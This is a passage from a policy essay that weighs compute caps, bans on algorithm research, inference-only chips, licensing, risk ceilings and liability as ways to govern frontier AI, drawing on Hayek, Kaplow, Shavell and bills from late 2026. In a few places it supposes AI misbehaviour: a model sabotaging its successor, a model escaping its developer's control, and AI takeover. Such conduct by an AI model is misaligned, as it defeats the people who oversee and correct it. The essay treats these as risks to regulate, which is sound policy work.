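A rule that companies must publish everything still requires some judgement to enforce. A company under such a rule may keep its best code out of its safety experiments, which would make the results less informative about the models it really uses. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code by prior approval, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could also ask the auditors for more redactions, case by case, and the auditors would have instructions to make sure that any advance in capabilities was still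 published. To decide such a request, an auditor has to recognise an advance in capabilities, which is the judgement that publication was supposed to replace. But a mistake matters less here, because the company reveals something useful or drops one experiment, and the rest of its research goes on.

The AI Futures Project would also begin with a small share, perhaps 5%, and raise it only when the arrangement advanced safety without advancing capabilities too much. Someone would have to decide what amount of capabilities progress is acceptable. As an alternative, it suggests that auditors might confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from any capabilities insights in it, which would require considerably more judgement than publication.

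However easy a minimum share is to enforce, it also differs from a cap in form. A cap limits what companies may do, whereas a 25% minimum requires them to use a quarter of their computers for a purpose the government has chosen. Hayek would have objected to that, but less than to an ordinary quota, since the percentages are the same for every company and no official allots chips to anyone. The AI Futures Project counts this uniformity as an advantage, because a government could not use equal percentages to punish a company it disliked. If a company bribed officials to ignore a breach, the corruption would also be easier to catch than under the risk ceilings that the group also proposes.

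A waiting period raises the same difficulty about safety research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that when Anthropic trains a model that goes beyond the existing frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model to help develop later ones, except for safety work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Counting the days takes little judgement, but if Congress copied the exemption, someone would have to decide what counts as safety work. The extension would also be discretionary unless the statute listed the grounds for it. In the same report, Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei talks a great deal about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could stop it.

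Under a similar rule, only models at least nine months old could help with AI research. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Some useful safety work would then have to rely on older models.

### Permitted and forbidden algorithms

As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models under a fixed cap on computation, so some supporters of a pause would restrict research on algorithms too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the scale of training with thresholds in FLOP and verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners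 use them. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

Inspectors can enforce the thresholds by counting, but they can't decide which research to stop that way. A method that needs a tenth of the chips makes an agreement harder to verify, because inspectors have a smaller operation to look for. People who have nothing to do with superintelligence may discover such methods. Suppose a mathematician finds a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers. Weather forecasters, film studios and AI developers all spend much of their computing time on such multiplication. An official deciding whether to forbid her next paper has to predict what other people will do with it, and then weigh better weather forecasts against cheaper AI. He is then steering research, with less information than the planner who allots tin.

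In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a researcher who worked on MIRI's treaty proposal acknowledges that telling benign AI activities from dangerous ones is a challenge for verification. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), also from MIRI, rates how ready the technology is for each possible measure. "High" means that there are no technological hurdles, "medium" that implementing the measure would take significant effort, and "low" that there are no working prototypes. The table below gives some of these ratings. The last column, which is not from the paper, names the main decision that each measure would leave to officials.

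| Measure | Readiness | What officials would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Set a compute threshold | High | Which number to use |
| Inspect data centres periodically | High | Whether the chips match the owner's declaration |
| Track key AI researchers | High | Who counts as a key researcher |
| Build inference-only hardware | Medium | Whether a chip design can train models efficiently |
| Define dangerous levels of capability | Medium | Which abilities are dangerous, and how to test for them |
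| Define and prohibit dangerous research on algorithms | Medium | What an idea might lead to |
| Control chips through mechanisms built into them | Low | Which uses the mechanism should block |

A measure's technical readiness is a poor guide to how much judgement its enforcement needs. Controls inside chips are the least ready, but once they work they might need hardly any judgement in particular cases. A ban on dangerous algorithm research would be difficult even with perfect technology for watching researchers, because no instrument can show what a half-finished idea will become. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international governmental authority over AI, but they reply that regulating dangerous AI after somebody has built it would be much more invasive and might not be possible.

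A legislature could reduce this discretion by listing banned techniques, as governments list banned drugs. Inspectors could then look for the listed techniques, though nobody can list a technique before it is invented. The legislature could also limit the size of experiments, which would turn the research ban back into a smaller compute cap. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the United States and China jointly develop guidelines for managing the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities. If these guidelines became precise enough, they might turn some of these judgements into published criteria.

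Supporters of a cap could also leave algorithm research unrestricted. One plan that Barnett and colleagues describe would stop the production of new AI chips worldwide. They think this might delay dangerous AI by decades even without restrictions on algorithm research, which they call a helpful extension. If they are right, governments could avoid the part of enforcement that most resembles planning. But the delay would be much shorter if algorithms improve as fast as in the higher estimates.

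### The gain-of-function pause

The United States has already tried to pause research defined by its likely results. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a virus new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work that people could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily transmitted between them through the air. Scientists could still test natural strains unless they could reasonably expect the tests to have the same effect.

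The definition depended on a forecast, and virologists do such experiments partly because they don't know what will happen. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) initially halted 21 projects and later exempted ten. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. To apply that test, an official had to judge how valuable a particular project was and how long it could wait.

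In one case officials replaced the forecast with something they could measure. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover a project on bat coronaviruses that involved a laboratory in Wuhan, but it required the researchers to stop work and report it if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. A technician can check whether a virus has passed that threshold. Scientists and politicians still dispute whether the project was gain-of-function research.

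The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual projects before funding. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, groups the pause with other moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, and contrasts these with moratoriums that became indefinite bans.

Hayek would have objected less to the NIH's discretion than to the same discretion over AI laboratories. The pause withheld public money, and he thought a government needs freedom of judgement when it manages its own resources. A virologist with private funding could continue, whereas a compute cap would forbid the work whoever paid for it. An official who could exempt "urgently necessary" training runs from the cap would therefore have power over what companies may do with their own chips.

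Lawmakers can write narrower exemptions, such as one for models that use only weather measurements, which an inspector could check by looking at the data. Hayek allowed exceptions that another general rule provides for, and this would be one. But the exemption would leave out some harmless and valuable runs that nobody had thought of when the law passed, and each of those would lead someone to ask for an official who can approve it.

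### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026 a group of researchers proposed using hardware for much of the enforcement. Their "hardwired" pause would halt the production of chips that can train frontier models and have factories make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and one of the group, told Nautilus that training requires certain operations which an inference-only chip would restrict. These chips would still run trained models efficiently, but even large numbers of them would be impractical for training a new one. The pause might last ten years.

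For new chips, this settles the line between training and inference at the factory. An inspector would examine a chip design and check that the factory makes nothing else, which is easier than watching what millions of chips do every day. Nobody has to interpret a statute when a chip can't do what the statute forbids.

The proposal also responds to a weakness of ordinary pauses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. Each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count the chips, and training would happen only in audited clusters. But compute would keep growing while both sides complied, so a government that secretly resumed training could reach the frozen frontier sooner. New chips that could not be used for training would add little to this danger.

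Officials would still have plenty to do, beginning with finding and registering the old chips. Holliday's colleague William Fithian, a statistician, argues that this is easy because the chips are expensive and leave long paper trails. A business that didn't tell the tax authorities about $10 million of computer equipment would lose a large deduction. Krueger (2026), another member of the group, estimates in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips.

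Whether this is enough depends on the limit. Suppose there are ten million such chips, so 0.1% is 10,000. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, so the missing chips would not get anyone past the present frontier soon. But at the chip speed assumed earlier, the missing chips would reach 10²⁵ in a little over 23 days. A census could therefore be good enough to enforce the hardwired pause but not the cap in the invented case.

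Until the new chips replaced the old ones, inspectors would also have to confirm that the old ones were not being used for training. Fithian says the tools for this are still in development. All of this work is fact-finding, though there is a lot of it.

Approving models is different. Krueger describes the new chips as able to run only approved models, and Holliday suggests that these could be models that have passed some safety standards. If "approved" meant only that the model was finished before the pause began, a clerk could draw up the list from dated records. If it meant that an authority considered the model safe enough, every model would need a licence, and how much judgement this required would depend on the tests. A third possibility is to build one model's parameters into the chip, which would make the approval almost impossible to reverse.

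Approval would also create a new problem. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three members of the group warn that the developers of existing frontier models could become privileged monopolists unless regulation stopped them from exploiting their position. If governments responded with price controls, they would be using a measure that Hayek rejected however carefully lawmakers drafted it.

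The same article suggests "scientific preserves", internationally governed places where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. Entry would be simple if there were enough chips for everyone who met the published conditions. If there were not, somebody would have to choose between, for example, a group modelling proteins and a group studying earthquakes, and would be in the same position as the office that allots scarce tin. An auction or a lottery would avoid that choice, but an auction would favour rich applicants and a lottery would give the weakest proposal the same chance as the best.

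The hardwired pause would replace many small decisions about how people use chips with a few large ones about which models and projects to allow. Officials would have less to inspect, but whoever made those few decisions would have far more influence over AI than an inspector who counts operations.

### The verdict

The judge in the invented case can settle most of it from documents. If the statute follows the European approach to counting, the practice problems count toward the total, and the laboratory exceeded the cap by 10²⁴ operations. Whether its claim to the safety research exemption succeeds depends on how the legislature wrote that exemption. If it covers only research that the laboratory published with its code, the judge has to find out whether the laboratory did so. If it just says "safety research", each side will call experts, and the next developer will learn little from the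 result.

The judge must then decide how much the laboratory was to blame. It may have honestly misread the counting rules, or its managers may have known they were over the limit and carried on. Criminal courts decide such questions every day, and a higher court can review the answer. A prosecutor's choice of whom to charge is harder to review, but a numerical cap makes favouritism easier to see, because anyone with the figures can ask why a laboratory at 1.1 × 10²⁵ is on trial and another at 3 × 10²⁵ is not.

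A statute can also limit discretion over the penalty. It might set a fine of $50 million for each 10²⁴ operations above the cap, so a small breach would cost $50 million and a run at ten times the cap would cost $4.5 billion. The Ban Act's maximum of 20 years in prison leaves much more discretion to the prosecutor and the judge. The negotiators of the test ban foresaw small errors and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

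Al Ramiah and colleagues would separate making the rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, which they compare to taxation. A tax code sets what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors look for mistakes afterwards. The separation matters for the knowledge problem as well as for honesty. An auditor who can neither change the cap nor choose the penalty has little chance to favour the projects she likes, however much she has learned about them.

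In a dispute between countries, there may be no judge with power over both sides. The talk on MIRI's treaty proposal discusses sanctions against violators and the destruction of their infrastructure. Governments would have to decide whether the evidence was good enough, whether sanctions had been given enough time to work and whether an attack might start a war. A treaty can define in advance what counts as a breach, but it can hardly settle those questions. An order to destroy a particular data centre is also a command, even if the rule its owner broke was simple.

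## Would licensing, risk ceilings or liability need less knowledge?

Legislators who reject a compute cap still need an alternative, even if they only leave the matter to the courts. They could require licences, limit a model's capabilities, limit the risk a company may run, or let victims sue. Capability, risk and harm are closer to what people worry about than a count of operations is, but they are harder to measure before a developer trains a model, so somebody has to exercise more judgement.

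### Ten cases

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the law professor and economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of two ways of making law. A rule, such as a speed limit, sets out what the law requires before people act. Under a standard, such as "reasonable care", a court decides most of this afterwards. Rules cost more to write because somebody has to study the problem first, while standards cost more to apply because everyone who wants to obey has to guess what a court would call reasonable, and the court then has to work it out. The better choice therefore depends largely on how often the law has to be applied.

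Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case to apply, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 per case to apply. For *n* cases, the rule costs 100 + *n* and the standard costs 10 + 10*n*, so they break even at ten cases. A speed limit applies to millions of drivers, so a rule is much cheaper.

Large training runs are rare. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five leading laboratories. If each trains two models a year that raise the question, there are ten cases a year. A rule about AI also goes out of date quickly. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that, under the House version of the Ban Act, the head of the new department would adjust the limit of 10²⁵ operations every year. If each adjustment requires a fresh study costing 100, the rule costs 330 over three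 years and the standard costs 310. On these invented figures, Kaplow's analysis slightly favours the standard.

The result depends on what counts as a case. Kaplow included people who have to find out what the law requires of them, whether or not they go to court. A laboratory that considers a dozen designs but trains only two models may have to ask its lawyers a dozen times. Legislators can also write a cap for much less than 100 if they guess the number, since the expensive part is finding out whether 10²⁵ is sensible.

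A standard postpones this study until a judge has to do it while deciding a case, with experts hired by each side. The delay has some value, because by then people will have learned things that nobody knew when the legislature met. That helps with harms that society can survive and correct, but after a catastrophe the knowledge comes too late. The podcaster Rob Wiblin also wants people to draft good laws before a shocking AI incident, because he expects that the typical legislator debating the subject afterward will know much less about it than those who work on it now.

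Kaplow also considered how well people follow laws whose meaning they can't predict, which the illustration leaves out. A developer who misjudges what a court will call reasonable may take too few precautions or abandon a harmless run. The losses from either mistake could far exceed the expense of lawyers and hearings.

The cost comparison also leaves out favouritism. Standards cost least when there are few cases, but that is also when officials know everybody involved. A traffic court that hears 10,000 speeding cases has little reason to favour one stranger over another, but an official who decides ten cases a year about five companies will know which of their chief executives has just criticised the president. Hayek valued the fact that lawmakers don't know whom a rule will hurt, whereas this official would know which company each decision hurts.

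### What a licence would add

A licensing office judges case by case, as a court does under a standard, but it decides before the developer acts, so it could prevent a catastrophe. It could also make fewer mistakes than a cap if it learned enough about each run.

In the earlier example, two of the 20 planned runs would lead to a disaster, and a cap stops all 20. An office that instead refuses nine in ten of the dangerous runs and one in five of the harmless ones would, on average, prevent 1.8 disasters and stop 3.6 harmless runs. Compared with the cap, it would let 14.4 more harmless runs go ahead and allow 0.2 more disasters. The office therefore does better than the cap unless the harm from a disaster is more than 72 times the value of a harmless run.

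If the licensing office catches only half of the dangerous runs, the figure falls from 72 to 14.4. So licensing is attractive for dangers that officials can recognise and society can survive. For a catastrophe thousands of times worse than the loss of a harmless run, even an excellent office would do worse than a cap, if the cap actually stops the dangerous runs.

Nobody knows what error rates a real office would have. If it decides before training, it has no model to test and must rely on plans and the behaviour of earlier models. If it waits until a company wants to release a model, it can test the model itself, but the company may already have used it internally for months. In comments on one blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that review before release can constrain companies only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every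 new model. The Institute also thinks that, with so few laboratories, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

### The bills of late 2026

During the autumn of 2026, American lawmakers proposed various mixtures of review, reporting and emergency powers. Their plans differ a great deal in how much discretion they give officials.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which is still only a framework, is the most discretionary proposal. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies valued at $1 billion or more would need the consent of Congress to do business, and would have to renew it every ten years. Smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority. High-risk systems would need approval before release, and company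 boards would have to include a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

A vote in Congress on whether one named company may exist is about as far from a general rule as legislation can be. Congress could publish criteria, but it could still ignore them in the next vote. To decide well, members would have to weigh everything the company does, including its future products. The framework also doesn't define "AI company", so a hospital that builds its own diagnostic model can't tell whether it needs a charter.

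The SAFE AI Act would leave officials much less to decide, because most models would go ahead without an official judging them. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), leading developers would have to maintain safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work, with civil penalties for violations. The government could stop a model only in an emergency, when it posed a serious and immediate danger.

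The sponsors have yet to write the wording that will determine whether the emergency power resembles Hayek's example of diseased cattle. A court can check an order if it may ask whether a model broke out of its test environment, but it can't do much if it may ask only whether the official believed there was a danger. The sponsors promise due process in the outline and were still asking for comments on the text in November. They also describe the bill as a floor, which would leave states free to adopt stricter rules and compare the results, the kind of competition Postrel calls for in her fifth criterion.

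The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would give much of the judging to private auditors. Its main requirements are independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Under an earlier draft, described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a federal centre would license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers, who would pay $1 million for each violation. The government would then have to decide which auditors are competent, which is easier than judging every model.

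Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, told Capitol Releases that nobody can write perfect rules and freeze them in place. He wants a market of competing verifiers whom the government holds accountable for real-world outcomes. This sounds like Hayek's idea of competition as a way to discover things, but customers can tell a good baker from a bad one within a week, while a verifier that overlooks a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe will probably look as good as its rivals for years. If developers choose their own verifier, lenient ones may also get more business.

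Trahan has been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. An auditor can find out from a company's records how much of the work its models did, so auditing self-improvement is mostly fact-finding until somebody has to decide how much is too much.

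Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want both a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. A duty of care is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so a developer would learn from the courts exactly what it requires.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which defines much more precisely when the government could block a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger must be foreseeable and close at hand, and it must threaten damage above $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

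Hayek would have approved of the judge's role, but the judge would have to predict how a model will behave and what people will do with it, with no record of similar disasters to go by. This summary of the draft also doesn't specify how probable the harm must be. A one in 20 chance and a one in 20,000 chance of killing 50 people are both risks, but a government that may act on the second has much wider power than one that must wait for the first.

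None of these plans is law, and The Standard reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. To override a veto, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin thinks would be hard to get for any strong bill.

### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading developers each proposed limits on AI that depend on what models can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, but wants a law that slows it down. His five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

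The last is closest to a compute cap. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would rather block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would choose the levels, and he suggests no figures.

Unlike the cap, a limit on capability does not loosen when somebody finds a more efficient training method. But the agency would have to know more, because it would need to decide which abilities matter, design tests for them, and choose a pass mark. It would then have to judge whether safety had kept pace, and there is no common unit for comparing a model's skill at hacking with its developer's skill at controlling it. The agency could make the law much more predictable by publishing a checklist of safeguards for each level, but it would be partly guessing at the safeguards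 for a model that nobody has built.

Under the plan, as Diario TI describes it, regulators could also block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk were unacceptable. "Unacceptable" has the same weakness as "reasonable", and here officials would apply it to one company's project at a time. Zvi has nearly the opposite worry in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He supports risk reports and audits but doubts that they will be effective, because he can't see how to specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. More discretion might help regulators catch such a company, but it might also help a dishonest regulator harass its rivals.

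OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, a few hours after Amodei's essay. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that the limit would rise in steps. Before each step, a company would have to show that it could handle the risks of the next level, beginning with whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. The plan includes no role for government and no penalty for a company that ignores it, so for now it is a proposal for an agreement among companies.

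OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a number for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. For example, a model that reads text in four-letter pieces with a perplexity of 16 predicts exactly as well as one that reads two-letter pieces with a perplexity of 4.

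A law could deal with that by requiring every laboratory to report a score per letter on the same secret text. A limit on that score would be nearly as definite as a compute cap, and a developer with better methods would reach it sooner. But it would miss gains from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, and lawmakers would still have to guess which score is dangerous.

### One per cent a month

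The AI Futures Project would go further and limit the risk itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's work over a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would count as the company's risk, and the government would forbid the company to exceed a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The 1% comes from an invented case in which assessors believe that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at nearly every mental task. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time at 75%, and think regulation could reduce it to around 40% without letting China get ahead. Spread over three leading companies and 18 months, a 40% risk works out at roughly 1% per company per month, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ is about 42%.

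The group admits that a 1% risk is enormously high. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread over a 720-hour month, a 1% risk of a failure that could mean human extinction is about 14,000 times as high per hour.

A monthly ceiling also limits how fast risk builds up but not the total risk. If the companies meet it by slowing down and take 36 months, the same 1% a month allows a total risk of about 66%. To keep the total at 40%, the government would have to lower the ceiling to just under 0.5%. So it needs to forecast how long the dangerous period will last as well as estimate the danger.

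Still, a ceiling on risk targets the danger better than a limit on compute. The AI Futures Project expects that holding research compute to a fixed share would add most of the extra time while models are fairly weak, but it wants that time later, when mistakes are worse and the models can help with safety research. A risk ceiling would also give a company a reason to withdraw a model it caught sabotaging its successor, whereas a compute cap would let the company keep using that model. And if a safer design needed ten times the computation, the company would have a reason to choose it under a risk ceiling, but a compute cap might forbid it.

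In one respect this is what Hayek asked for, because the company decides how to reduce the risk and can use knowledge that no official has. It may find that watching its models more closely costs less than training them differently, just as the canner found that glass jars cost less than tin. But the risk figure comes from what assessors believe, not from buying and selling, as the price of tin did.

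Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.9% and 4%. With equal weights the average is 1.7%, and the company has broken the law. If the most worried assessor's weight falls to a tenth and the other two share the rest equally, the average is just under 0.9%, and the company is within the law. Whoever sets the weights could decide the case without learning anything about the company's models.

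Assessors would learn from experience very slowly, because a safe year hardly helps them tell a high-risk company from a low-risk one. A company whose true risk is 1% a month has an 89% chance of getting through a year safely, and one whose true risk is 0.1% a month has a 99% chance.

A risk ceiling is easy to abuse because it depends on assessors' judgement. The AI Futures Project concedes that a hostile government could misuse risk assessments more easily than equal limits on compute, since nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Companies would also press assessors to find their models safe. The group calls the ceiling its best guess at the ideal system, but recommends starting with a simple pause or minimum compute shares while assessors gain experience.

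### Waiting for the harm

Liability spares officials most forecasting, because a court acts after somebody has been hurt. Dickinson would rely mainly on this common-law approach. How much the court must know depends on the kind of liability. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the court must find out which precautions were available and what they would have cost. Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was, so the court needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was.

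Strict liability can work much like the price of tin. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot sometimes recommends the wrong dose, causing injuries that come to $2 million a year. The chatbot's developer could prevent nearly all of them with an extra check that costs $300,000. If the developer has to pay for the injuries, it will install the check, and no official needs to know that the check or the chatbot exists.

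In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell named four things that decide whether liability or regulation works better:

- who knows more about the risk, the people who create it or the regulator;
- whether the people who cause harm can pay for it;
- whether their victims are likely to sue;
- what each system costs to run.

For the chatbot, all four favour liability. The developer has the records of what went wrong and knows how to fix it, while an official would have to learn both. The developer can also afford $2 million. An injured patient knows which pharmacy gave the advice and has a good reason to sue. Courts act only when somebody is hurt, whereas an inspector would have to examine safe chatbots too. A compute cap would not help here, because even a small model can recommend the wrong dose.

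Liability works less well even for ordinary harm when the losses are small and scattered. If a chatbot overcharges a million people by $5 each, few will sue on their own, though a group action may solve this.

Catastrophic harm seems different because, although developers know their own models better than officials do, neither knows how likely a catastrophe is. Shavell thought regulators might know more where learning about a risk takes research that no single firm would pay for. A government may also know from its intelligence services who is trying to make a biological weapon.

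A greater obstacle to liability is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. The training run discussed earlier has a one in ten chance of a discovery worth $5 billion and a one in 100 chance of an accident that costs $100 billion, so allowing it loses society $500 million on average. If the company planning the run is worth $20 billion and would keep the full value of the discovery, its average gain is $500 million. Its average damages are only $200 million, because it can't pay more than it is worth. The company would therefore go ahead even if the courts worked perfectly.

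The largest developers could pay for a lot of damage. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost $3 trillion, and after human extinction there would be no people or courts left to enforce liability.

Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to assess the risk. But an insurer would have to set a premium without any record of past catastrophes, and a catastrophe might bankrupt it. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters. This could influence developers while they are still able to pay, but it requires the forecasting that liability was supposed to avoid. If an accident had a one in 10,000 chance of turning into the $3,000 billion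 catastrophe, the extra damages would be $300 million. If the chance was one in 1,000, they would be $3 billion. A jury would have to choose between these figures using much the same evidence as the risk assessors have.

Lawsuits are also less likely to succeed after a catastrophe. If someone made a pathogen with help from two chatbots, a textbook and a friend, the victims' families might never learn which chatbots he used, and each developer would blame the other. Only administrative cost still favours liability, because courts spend nothing on disasters that do not happen, but that saving is tiny compared with the harm a catastrophe would cause.

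Shavell concluded that a society often needs both liability and regulation, because neither covers all the risks well. Amodei takes the same view in a passage that Zvi quotes and agrees with. He wants companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed an AI statute, but he denies that liability alone would make AI safe. A compute cap can easily be combined with liability, because a developer who stays below the cap can still be sued if its model recommends a wrong dose.

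Liability still requires somebody to define reasonable care for a large AI model. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint it reviewed states liability for severe harm as a single principle but omits the workable standard on which the rest depends. Courts could develop a standard case by case, but with so few developers, enough cases might take years to arise. Liability can also discourage companies from writing down what they know, as the legal advice quoted by Casper and colleagues showed.

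Several states have moved towards rules that put such knowledge on record. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that after the fight over SB 1047, state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. Bills in California, New York and Michigan would make large developers publish how they assess risks and keep their models secure. If a model later hurt somebody, a court could first ask whether the company had followed its own published plan, a much easier question than whether the plan was reasonable.
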